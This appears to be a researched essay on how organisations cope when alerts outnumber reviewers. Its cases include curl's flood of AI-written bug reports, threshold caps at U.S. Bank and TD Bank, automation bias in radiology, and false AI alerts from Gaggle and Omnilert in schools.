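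By one calculation, Chicago would need 36% more officers to remove the delay in arrival. That figure is much less reliable than the estimate of the delay itself, because it is extrapolated from daily differences in staffing to a far larger force.

SoundThinking's most detailed reply is to a different analysis. Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, and UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that police then reached Priority 1 calls other than gunshots 4.2 minutes faster in the areas that had had sensors. SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, raises serious objections in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. He says that times also improved by about 2 minutes elsewhere, that the analysis compares a summer with a winter, and that the areas without sensors had much less gun crime. Robert Vargas, the sociologist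 behind the analysis, told a city council committee that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

The objections are much weaker against Topper and Ferrazares, who compared districts on the same dates, which removes seasonal effects. They also measured changes within each district rather than differences between violent and quiet ones. Clark also complains that the Justice Project left out gunshot calls, but one has to look at the other calls to find out what alerts displace.

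His strongest point is that police reach gunfire sooner with the system, by about 2.4 minutes in Chicago's own data. An article from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, also reports faster responses to gunfire. He cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that the system probably saved about 85 lives a year. However, VerBruggen looked at 160 cases in 2024 where officers aided a gunshot victim after an alert, and found that all but eight also had a 911 call, though the alert may still have come first. Police can also reach shootings sooner but everyone else later, and a city would need to weigh the two. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun victims or gun arrests, and took no position on whether cities should buy the system.

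### When sending a report costs almost nothing

The number of gunshot alerts has some limit, because each one requires a gunshot or at least a loud noise. Reports of security flaws in software no longer have a similar limit. Researchers and amateurs send them to whoever maintains the software, where they form the same kind of queue as surveillance alerts, because someone has to check each one. Ellis, who helped build such queues at the company Bugcrowd, writes in *Needle problem?* (2026) that AI has cut the effort of writing and sending a report to almost nothing.

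Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that manufacturers build into many kinds of devices. The project received so many junk reports during 2025 that on 1 February 2026 it stopped paying rewards for reports. The junk then largely disappeared, but people kept sending reports, and almost all of them had used AI (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). By May the project was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024 (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*).

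Better reports did not reduce the work. They were too long and detailed for the team to dismiss at a glance, and most still turned out not to be security flaws. In his weekly email of 11 April, Stenberg counted seven new reports, of which the team confirmed one. The others tended to describe ordinary bugs or, in several recent cases, unclear documentation.

A correct report takes even longer. Stenberg says the team has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. He spends almost all his days on this, and has found that unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive, "the backlog just grows". Other work on curl has to wait because security reports, he says, trump "all other things in the project".

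Reviewers fall further behind when reports arrive in bursts. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and submitted 22 issues at once. When Stenberg wrote about it on 12 June, the team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. The number of confirmed flaws awaiting announcement had risen from 13 to 18 in a week.

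Many of these reports are useful. The curl release that Stenberg announced for 14 October was to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough that the project moved the release earlier. But the reports did not come with money for more reviewers. Stenberg writes that he envies projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because some then got funding to hire full-time engineers.

Microsoft has a similar problem despite having far more staff. According to figures Ellis relays from a talk by Joe Miller, reports to the company's programme have risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw does not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%.

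At 24%, about 2,400 reports a month lead to no repair. If each takes an hour to review, they occupy about 19 engineers for six hours a day. Before the tenfold rise, about 1,000 reports came in each month, so even if 42% had led to no repair, they would have occupied only three or four engineers.

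## Choosing which alerts people see

After its camera traffic and watchlist both double, the hypothetical city gets 4,036 alerts a day, but its nine reviewers can check only 1,080. If the city hires no more reviewers and each review still takes 3 minutes, something has to determine which 1,080 alerts they see.

### Two rules for a threshold

One rule starts from the cost of a miss. Let p be the probability that an alert is correct, H the harm that a review would prevent if it is, and c the cost of the review. The review is worth doing when pH is greater than c, so the threshold is:

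p* = c / H

Suppose a 3-minute review costs the city $2, and missing a wanted person does $400 of harm on average. The city should then review every alert with at least a 0.5% chance of being correct. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of alerts, so if twice as many alerts meet it, the city has to pay for twice as many reviews.

The other rule starts from the number of alerts the team has time to review each day. The software ranks the day's alerts by score, and the team reviews the top k, where k is that number. The threshold is the score of the kth alert, so it rises as more high-scoring alerts arrive.

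The table applies this capacity rule to the city. It assumes that the original 1,009 alerts fall into three bands: 270 with high scores (6 correct), 270 with medium scores (2 correct), and 469 with low scores (1 correct). All three bands grow in proportion.

| Alerts a day | Bands reviewed | Alerts reviewed | Correct alerts seen | Correct alerts unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,009 | High, medium, low | 1,009 | 9 | 0 |
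| 2,018 | High, medium | 1,080 | 16 | 2 |
| 4,036 | High | 1,080 | 24 | 12 |

The team finds 24 wanted people a day instead of 9, but a third of the correct alerts now go unseen, where none did before. A manager who watches only the number of people found will be pleased and miss this. The setting k stayed at 1,080, and nobody decided that leaving those alerts unseen was acceptable.

The city's choices about which alerts to review still imply how much it will spend to find one more wanted person. At the start, it reviewed low-scoring alerts, of which one in 469 is correct, so at $2 a review it was willing to spend $938 per person found. At the end, it turns down medium-scoring alerts, which would cost only $270 per person found, even though the harm a wanted person does has not changed.

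Under the cost rule, with a miss costing $400, the city would review the high and medium bands at every volume. That takes 540 reviews a day at the start, half the team's capacity, and 2,160 at the end, twice its capacity. So the cost rule is not always the more cautious one. Applied literally, it would leave reviewers idle on a quiet day while one correct alert went unseen. Using their idle time costs almost nothing extra, so the team might as well continue down the list.

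The cost rule also needs numbers that are hard to get. Few organisations will put a number on the harm of missing a terrorist or an abused child, and the software's score is often not a probability. A face-recognition score of 0.64, for example, measures similarity and does not mean a 64% chance of a match. By contrast, a manager can work out k from the staff rota, which probably explains much of its appeal.

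### U.S. Bank's monthly quota

American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest, limited its monitoring alerts to the number its staff could review from at least 2009 until 2014.

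The bank's software gave each account a monthly score for how unusual its transactions were, and also ran 22 fixed rules, called Queries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the vendor had recommended that the scoring tool produce a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of every alert above a given level of risk. The bank reviewed up to 1,500 of these alerts a month in 2004 but only 500 by 2009, even though it had grown. An account with a high score could therefore escape review because other accounts had scored higher that month. The bank also capped the number of alerts from the six Queries that produced the most.

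For much of this time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, it still had only about 30. An employee noted that the number of Query alerts they reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". The bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff.

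Another rule suppressed new Query alerts on any account that had had one in the past 90 days. This spared investigators some repeats, but it applied even when the earlier alert had led to a report. A review of three Queries for 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. The bank also ignored many alerts that were not suppressed. In June 2013, its system flagged the wire transfers of more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and staff reviewed fewer than 100.

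### What lay below the line

U.S. Bank knew what its caps excluded because from 2007 it ran *below-the-line testing*, which means reviewing a sample of cases below the threshold to learn what is being missed. Investigators examined alerts that ranked just below a cap as if they had cleared it. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had examined over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The Justice Department gives a range of 30% to 80% for the same tests.

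At a rate of 50%, the bank would have found one reportable transaction for every two reviews. By the cost rule, a bank that declines to review such alerts values catching a suspicious transaction at less than the cost of two reviews. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it stopped them because the results showed a problem the bank was not fixing.

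An outside consultant repeated the exercise in 2014. Of 68 accounts that had fallen below the Query caps, 26 (38%) showed activity for which the consultant could find no reasonable explanation. The sample is small, so even if it was random, the true share could be from about 27% to 50%. Of 97 accounts below the scoring tool's cap, 21 showed such activity.

These percentages don't apply to everything the caps suppressed. Alerts just below the cutoff tend to be the most suspicious of those left out, and lower-ranked alerts yield fewer reports. The consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports if it had kept the monthly cap on its scoring tool at 1,000 between April 2006 and December 2008, rather than cutting it to 500. That is one report for about every 29 extra alerts. Whether to go that far down the list is debatable, but there is hardly a case against reviewing alerts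 when half of them are reportable. A tester who wants to know where to stop should therefore sample alerts at several depths.

Regulators later had the bank re-examine parts of the period. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million, so roughly 9% of the alerts led to a report. The re-examination also covered high-risk customers and money transfers that the bank had never monitored properly, and it is unclear how many of the reports were due to the caps. FinCEN attributes 1,528 to suppressed alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes 987 to the caps and to narrow Queries, but the items in its list add up to 1,554, well short of its own total.

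Case reviewers could not have corrected this because they never saw the missing alerts. The people overseeing the programme also had trouble seeing the problem. In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps as a risk, but a senior compliance official deleted the references to them. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million, and the bank's parent company faced $613 million in total, according to Cheung, who covered the case for S&P Global Market Intelligence. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

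### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, kept most of its transactions out of the ranking. The facts come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted in its plea agreement of October 2024. From about 2011, its software did not monitor most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank, or domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries American wages and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the system left out 92% of transactions by number (more than 14.6 billion) and 74% by value (over $18.3 trillion).

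These figures imply that the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000, so the bank was to some extent focusing its monitoring on larger payments. The Justice Department acknowledges that the unmonitored transactions included lower-risk ones. But for more than a decade, nobody at the bank systematically reviewed the exclusions. Employees repeatedly proposed ways to monitor the excluded types of transaction, and managers rejected the proposals.

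A system can also cover a type of payment but almost never raise alerts about it. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to two existing rules. The rules raised an alert when a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But personal Zelle payments were limited to $10,000 over 30 days, so they could hardly ever trigger an alert. In 2021 executives told their regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

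After another bank, evidently U.S. Bank, settled with the Justice Department in February 2018, a TD Bank compliance executive told an internal committee that the other bank had "either ignored or discontinued" its below-the-line tests. She said that TD Bank tested below the threshold of all its rules, but it had effectively stopped by then for lack of resources. From 2018 to 2022, it tested only one of about 40 rules.

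Cost seems a better explanation than a shortage of reviewers for both the exclusions and the later backlog of alerts. The bank expected its departments to keep their budgets flat, and the few changes it made to its rules almost all reduced the number of alerts and the cost of reviewing them. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review in 2018, and that the next year the bank's global head of anti-money-laundering work responded to the overload partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank neither admitted nor denied these further findings. That backlog cannot have caused the exclusions, which were already in place years earlier.

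Three money-laundering networks moved at least $671 million through the bank. One of them, led by Da Ying Sze, accounted for about $474 million, and he sometimes deposited more than a million dollars in cash in a single day. The bank had switched off several rules for spotting large cash deposits by businesses in 2011, saying it intended to adjust them, and had left them off. It agreed to a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452.4 million and a civil penalty of $1.3 billion, as ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported.

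Below-the-line testing would not have uncovered most of the gap even if the bank had kept it up, because the tests sample cases that score just under a threshold and these transactions had no score. To learn what an exclusion misses, a bank has to randomly sample the excluded transactions.

Both banks already had monitoring software and restricted what it could flag, much as Oakland's police switched off alerts they could not answer. This does not fit the claim that organisations respond to a shortage of reviewers by automating more. The outcome was still the one the claim predicts, because most of what the banks excluded got no human attention, but it happened without new technology.

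### Ranking the queue

An organisation that cannot review every alert can rank them by risk, multiplying the probability of harm by its size. Ranking by probability alone puts a likely but trivial case above an unlikely but serious one. The ranking should also account for review time. Suppose one alert has a 10% chance of preventing $1,000 of harm and takes 30 minutes to review, while another has a 2% chance of preventing the same harm and takes 3 minutes. Reviewing the first prevents an expected $3.33 of harm per minute, compared with $6.67 for the second, so a team that is short of time should review the second one first.

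*Learning to defer* is a more elaborate method for systems in which software decides some cases itself and passes the rest to people. It passes on the cases where human review is expected to reduce errors the most, which are not always the ones where the software is least certain. Suppose the software is wrong about 40% of very blurred faces and a reviewer is wrong about 38%, while for faces in hats the error rates are 30% and 5%. A learning-to-defer model estimates both error rates and sends the reviewer the faces in hats.

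When reviewers have limited time, the model sends them a case only if the software's error rate exceeds the reviewer's by more than a minimum, λ. Engineers set λ to keep the number of these cases within the workload limit. If the volume grows and the staff does not, λ has to rise, as the threshold does under the capacity rule. The method makes better use of the available reviewers, but when the team is overloaded, the software will still handle some cases that a person would have judged better.

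Even with good scores, reviewers may never see the low-ranked alerts in an overloaded queue. In the city with 4,036 alerts a day, reviewers spend the whole day on high-scoring alerts. A medium-scoring alert left over from Monday waits behind 1,080 new high-scoring ones on Tuesday and another 1,080 on Wednesday. The software could raise an alert's rank as it ages, but each old alert that moves up displaces a newer one with a higher score.

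The city could instead set aside 5% of its capacity, or 54 reviews a day, for a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise leave unseen. Of those 2,956 alerts, 12 are correct, so the sample would find a wanted person about every four or five days. The same 54 reviews would find about 1.2 wanted people a day if spent on high-scoring alerts. The city would therefore find roughly one fewer wanted person a day in exchange for learning what the ranking misses, which may be why managers under pressure cut this kind of work first.

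Skipping the sample also limits what the software can learn, which is harder to notice. An alert is labeled correct or false only if somebody reviews it, so if the city retrains its software on reviewed alerts, it trains on the high-scoring band alone. Suppose the software gives many wanted people low scores because of a new camera angle. Nobody reviews their alerts, so the training data contains nothing that would raise their scores in the next version. If the engineers treat unreviewed alerts as false, the next version will score these people even lower.

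Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a related result for fraud detection. When software has handled payments without review and their outcomes are still unknown, the records so far could be the same whether the software is right about all of these payments or wrong about all of them. No analysis of the records can tell which is true without some assumption about the unseen outcomes. Deng's solution is to audit a random sample and assume a limit on how fast the risk can change after the audit. The audits can supply evidence about past payments, but someone still has to justify that limit.

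### A ranker that did worse than counting

A sophisticated ranking may be worse than a very simple one. *CTO*, a preprint published in October (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), tested a small language model for computer security on 1,588,769 alerts from six environments, with the attacks already labelled. Grouping the alerts by machine, type and five-minute interval gave 47,064 groups, of which 1,621 belonged to attacks. The model ranked the groups, and the test assumed that analysts could review the top quarter each hour.

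The quarter of groups that the model ranked highest contained 6.0% of the attack groups. A ranking based only on the number of alerts kept 42.4%. Choosing groups at random would have kept about 25%, so the model was ranking attack groups well below average. The larger models in the comparison did not do much better, keeping between 5.7% and 8.1%.

In the test, the model received only the type of alert and a rough count. Just 181 distinct descriptions covered all 47,064 groups, so thousands of groups must have had identical scores. Mayoral-Vilches therefore treats the result as evidence against ranking from these inputs alone. A model that also received a record of what had happened on the machine before the alert might do far better.

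The share of groups kept may also be too harsh a measure, because analysts do not need every alert from an attack to discover it. One of the larger models kept only 7.8% of the attack groups but caught part of 30 of the 48 attack stages. Counting also missed more than half of the attack groups, and it would give a low rank to an intruder who raises few alerts. An organisation considering a learned ranker can still run the same comparison on its past alerts with little effort, using a simple count and a random order as baselines.

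### When the average fits but the day does not

A threshold that suits the average day can overload reviewers on many other days. In Deng's August 2026 preprint, software approves payments with low fraud scores, blocks those with high ones and sends the rest to analysts. Analysts also audit a random sample of the payments the software would otherwise decide alone. Deng simulated this on three public datasets and counted how often the analysts' workload exceeded a limit of 30% or 50% of all transactions.

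| Dataset | Average share reviewed | Periods above a 30% limit | Periods above a 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 24.1% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Card transactions | 46.0% | 55.8% | 40.8% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 43.1% | 99.2% | 10.8% |

A manager with enough analysts to review 50% of card transactions would have been short-staffed in two periods out of five, even though the average workload was 46%. The workload depended on recent audits. When they showed that low-scoring payments were safe, the software approved most of them. When there were too few audits to show this, it sent every transaction to the analysts, and their workload at the 95th percentile was 100% of transactions.

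More auditing can therefore reduce the total work, up to a point. For online payments, with results arriving after three days, auditing 5% of cases left analysts reviewing 27.0% of all payments. Auditing 10% lowered this to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6% because the audits took up much of the analysts' time.

The simulation counts reviews but doesn't model how long they take, when shifts start or how queues build up. Real teams could postpone some excess work until a quieter period, so exceeding the limit does not always leave a payment unreviewed. Before fixing a threshold, a manager can test it on several months of past data and check the worst days as well as the average. If the threshold then changes with the workload, someone should record each change, because otherwise nobody can later tell which alerts the team would have seen on a quieter day.

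### Child-abuse reports in the United States

In the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual abuse online, technology companies set the thresholds for reporting, and police do most of the work of investigating. Federal law requires companies to report apparent abuse material that they find and can penalise them if they do not. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes them to police in the United States and abroad. Companies have reason to set a low threshold because they face no comparable penalty for reporting too much and most of the extra work falls to police.

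The centre received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the drop came from *bundling*, in which a company combines many reports about the same viral image or event into one. The centre counted 29.2 million separate incidents in the 2024 reports, so bundling would explain more than half of the drop. Bundling saves police from opening the same material thousands of times, but it does not reduce the number of people they may need to investigate.

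Reports involving generative AI rose from 67,000 in all of 2024 to 485,000 in the first half of 2025. AI companies submitted some of them. AI-generated images can add a step for investigators, who may have to establish whether a picture shows a real child before they know whether there is anyone to rescue.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from the centre in 2024 and found 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law. The remaining 48% is not the scanning software's false-alarm rate, because a company may correctly report something that is not a crime in Germany. A queue in which about half the reports are relevant is excellent by the standards of the invented city, but each relevant report can require a full investigation.

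Police also struggle to tell which reports to investigate first. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford University study, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at technology companies, at the centre and in law enforcement. Officers described reports that looked much alike on arrival, though one might lead to a person who was abusing a child and another might not. Companies often left out details that would have helped officers tell them apart. A better ranking formula would help little with such reports, but companies could make them easier to rank by filling in more of the form.

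## Making the review of each alert more than a formality

Ranking determines which alerts a person opens, but it does not ensure that the person does more than click "confirm" or "dismiss". Reviewers can correct the machine's mistakes only if they have enough time, information that did not come from the machine, the authority to overrule it, and a duty to record their reasons.

Suppose a reviewer in the invented city gets a match between a passer-by and a wanted man. If she sees only the software's score, extra time won't help her. With both photographs she can compare ears and scars, and with the man's file she may find that he is already in prison. To have the authority to reject the match, she needs a "dismiss" button, officers in the street who receive her decision and follow it, and a manager who won't punish her for a reasonable dismissal that later proves wrong. A useful record of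 her decision gives a reason that a colleague can check, such as "scar on the stored photograph, none on the camera image".

Even reviewers who have all of this make mistakes, and psychologists have found some regular patterns in them.

### Attention over a long watch

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. In an experiment he published in 1948, air force cadets watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one.

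Professional camera operators seem to sustain their attention better. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) asked 42 of them to spot four types of behaviour in a 90-minute video. As a group, they spotted about as many instances at the end as at the beginning. The researchers then added 31 students who had never done the job, and split the operators into generalists and specialists according to the surveillance they did at work. The averages per person come from the thesis behind the study, Donald's *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*.

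| | Found in minutes 0–30 | Minutes 30–60 | Minutes 60–90 | Share of all targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 43% | 6.7 |
| Generalists | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 44% | 20.8 |
| Specialists | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 60% | 13.5 |

The 42 professionals found 55% of the behaviours. Only the students' and generalists' performance declined after half an hour. The specialists found the most behaviours but also raised twice as many false alarms as the students, and the two groups scored the same on a measure that combined detections and false alarms.

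The decline over a watch is mainly a reason not to have people stare at raw video. It matters less when people review a queue of alerts, where a different problem arises.

### When almost every alert is wrong

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they look straight at them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005 with volunteers who searched images resembling X-rays of luggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

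Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a session where half of the women had cancer, radiologists missed 12% of the same cases. In North American breast screening, three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

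People probably miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for this explanation. The amount of evidence people demanded rose by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets became rare, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change reliably, and professional experience made no significant difference. People also answer "absent" faster and look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

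The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which may mean that journals did not publish some weaker results. In laboratory studies, researchers also often tell volunteers after each image whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback increases the shift. Alert reviewers seldom get such quick feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller. But the radiologists in the 2013 study still missed more than twice as many cancers while doing their normal job.

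Some reluctance is reasonable. Let p be the share of alerts that are correct. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes low should confirm an alert when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false confirmation / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the alert were correct than if it were false. When half of the alerts are correct and a miss is as bad as a false confirmation, the ratio has to exceed 1 to justify confirming an alert. When 1% are correct, it has to exceed 99. If 1% are correct but a miss is 99 times as bad as a false confirmation, the threshold falls back to 1.

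Employers usually want reviewers to treat a miss as worse than a false alarm, but a manager who counts all errors equally encourages them to dismiss alerts. In the invented city, where 9 of 1,009 alerts are correct, a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time.

### Better filters and the rare correct alert

If the city's reviewers dismissed 30% of correct alerts, the police would miss nearly three wanted people a day even though somebody had reviewed every alert. Whether buying a filter would help depends on which alerts it removes, because that determines the precision of the reviewer's queue, which is the share of alerts in it that are correct.

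Suppose a filter discards half of all alerts regardless of whether they are correct. The team's work halves, but still only 0.9% of the alerts they open are correct, so they have as much reason as before to expect a false alarm. Suppose instead that a different filter removes 90% of the false alarms from the original queue and none of the correct alerts. The queue shrinks to 109 alerts, of which 8% are correct.

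Even the second filter may fix only part of the problem. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference between the rare and common conditions. Raising the rate from 0.9% to 8% would therefore undo about 0.4 of a standard deviation, compared with an average shift of 1.8. This extrapolates from their result, since most of the experiments used rates of 2% to 5% and few went below 1%. The second filter would still give reviewers far more time for each alert, which could itself help.

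If precision climbs much higher, the likely mistake becomes confirming a false alert. With London's match threshold, the city would have 11 alerts a day, nine of them correct. A reviewer who has confirmed nearly everything for a month will probably confirm the next alert too, even if it is wrong.

### Accepting what the machine suggests

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that normally announced events requiring a response. When the computer failed to announce some events, these students responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without a computer. Students with the computer also followed its wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters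 had told them that the gauges were always right.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on this bias and on complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system. Both affected experts as well as beginners. Practice did not cure complacency. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which also affected people working in teams. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks competing for their attention, as reviewers with long queues do.

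Newer work with AI advice gives similar results. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped a great deal, unlike in the research on rare targets, but it did not fully protect radiologists from being misled.

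### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these experiments put one person in front of a screen for a single session, with no colleague to ask and no arrest depending on the decision. A police reviewer can request another camera angle or radio the officer in the street. She may also be more careful than a student, because a mistake could lead to someone being wrongly detained. But she may be six hours into her shift, with a supervisor watching the backlog.

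The tasks also differ, because Mackworth's cadets looked for a signal that vanished at once, whereas an alert normally stays on the screen until someone closes it. Donald also cites studies in which control room operators often looked away from the displays to do other things, so tests in which everyone watches a video may overstate how much people see at work.

These experiments are good evidence of the kind of mistake to expect, but no one can apply the 30% miss rate to a particular bank or police force. A team that wants its own figure has to review some cases whose answers somebody already knows.

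### Trying the remedies

Airport scanners occasionally insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, and the screener has to report it. This gives screeners some targets to find when they would otherwise see hardly any, and it measures how many they catch.

Inserting test cases has a mixed record of improving detection. Donald added graphics to surveillance video and asked operators to report them, hoping that this would help them notice real incidents, but the groups that received the graphics found no more incidents than the group that did not. In simulated breast screening, planted cases did not improve detection over having a second person read each image, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only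 bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased the detection of rare ones, but they also increased false alarms.

Test cases also take time to review. To raise the share of correct alerts in the city's queue from 0.9% to 10%, a manager would have to plant about 102 a day. The team would then have 1,111 reviews a day and capacity for 1,080, so a backlog would build up. The team does have time for a handful of planted cases a day, which over a few months would give a usable estimate of how many correct alerts it dismisses.

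Some experimenters have changed people's expectations with false feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a study that labelled some correct "absent" answers as misses, which made volunteers readier to report a target. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report one. An employer who tried this would have to indefinitely deceive the staff, who would presumably find out.

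Rotating reviewers between tasks addresses fatigue. In *Understanding The Challenges of CCTV Monitoring*, the security contractor SecuriGroup recommends about 20 minutes of intensive monitoring at a time. That fits the older research, though the specialists in Donald's study kept going for 90 minutes. Rotation adds little work if people swap between tasks they would do anyway. But correct alerts are just as rare for a rested reviewer who takes over the same queue.

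A second reader can catch what the first one missed. If two people each dismiss 30% of correct alerts, and their mistakes are independent, both will dismiss only 9%. In practice, both tend to misjudge the same blurred photographs, so the gain is smaller. Pairing searchers was one of the remedies that failed for Wolfe's group. To catch misses, the second reader has to go through everything the first one dismissed, which nearly doubles the work in the city's queue.

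Another remedy is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar designs on 199 people. People accepted wrong AI advice less often with these designs than when the advice was simply explained, but they disliked the designs. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. The method makes a reviewer more independent, so it helps most where her own judgement is good.

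Even if a manager hides the score, the reviewer still knows that the software flagged this face, since otherwise she would not be looking at it. Mixing in some unflagged faces would restore her uncertainty but give her more faces to review. Hiding the score adds no work, and it would be my first choice of remedy for automation bias where reviewers can see the original evidence.

### Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

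Gaggle software scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts for signs of violence, self-harm or nudity. Fortune (2025) reported that about 1,500 American school districts use it on some 6 million pupils. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework.

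That is about four alerts a day, and more than a third of them warranted attention. So neither overload nor the extreme rarity of real concerns explains what went wrong when Gaggle flagged an art class's photographs as nudity and automatically deleted them from the pupils' accounts. According to the campaign group EFF, administrators called in nearly the whole class to explain the photographs because the software did not show what it had flagged. One girl, whose account appears in the AI Incident Database, said that security guards took her out of a lesson for questioning. She later worked out that the flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops.

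Administrators could probably have settled the matter by glancing at the photographs. Without the photographs, they had to question the pupils, so the review itself did the harm. Some pupils eventually showed that the alarm was false by producing their own copies.

The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. It also says that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which would be a strong reason to keep some form of monitoring. Current and former pupils have sued over the monitoring. Neither the number of threats nor the number of non-issues shows how well officials reviewed the alerts, because the officials themselves decided which alerts were non-issues and nobody has independently checked their decisions.

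The law can also keep reviewers from treating an alert as minor. In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old had made in a chat with friends, and police arrested her the same morning. A 2023 state law requires schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence against them to the police. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". A school that fears breaking such a law has little reason to read the whole conversation first.

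### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system called Omnilert flagged a bag of crisps in a pupil's hand as a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. The school district's safety staff and a police representative looked at the images and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Police still arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the pupils, according to the lawsuit that four of them filed in November 2026.

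The sequence comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

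Under the district's procedure, only the central safety staff decide whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts "for awareness purposes". But Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people received this alert, five from the schools and ten from the police. The principal opened the link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The Baltimore Banner reported that enlarging the picture on a phone could hide the cancellation message, and that the principal noticed the message only after police had cleared the grounds.

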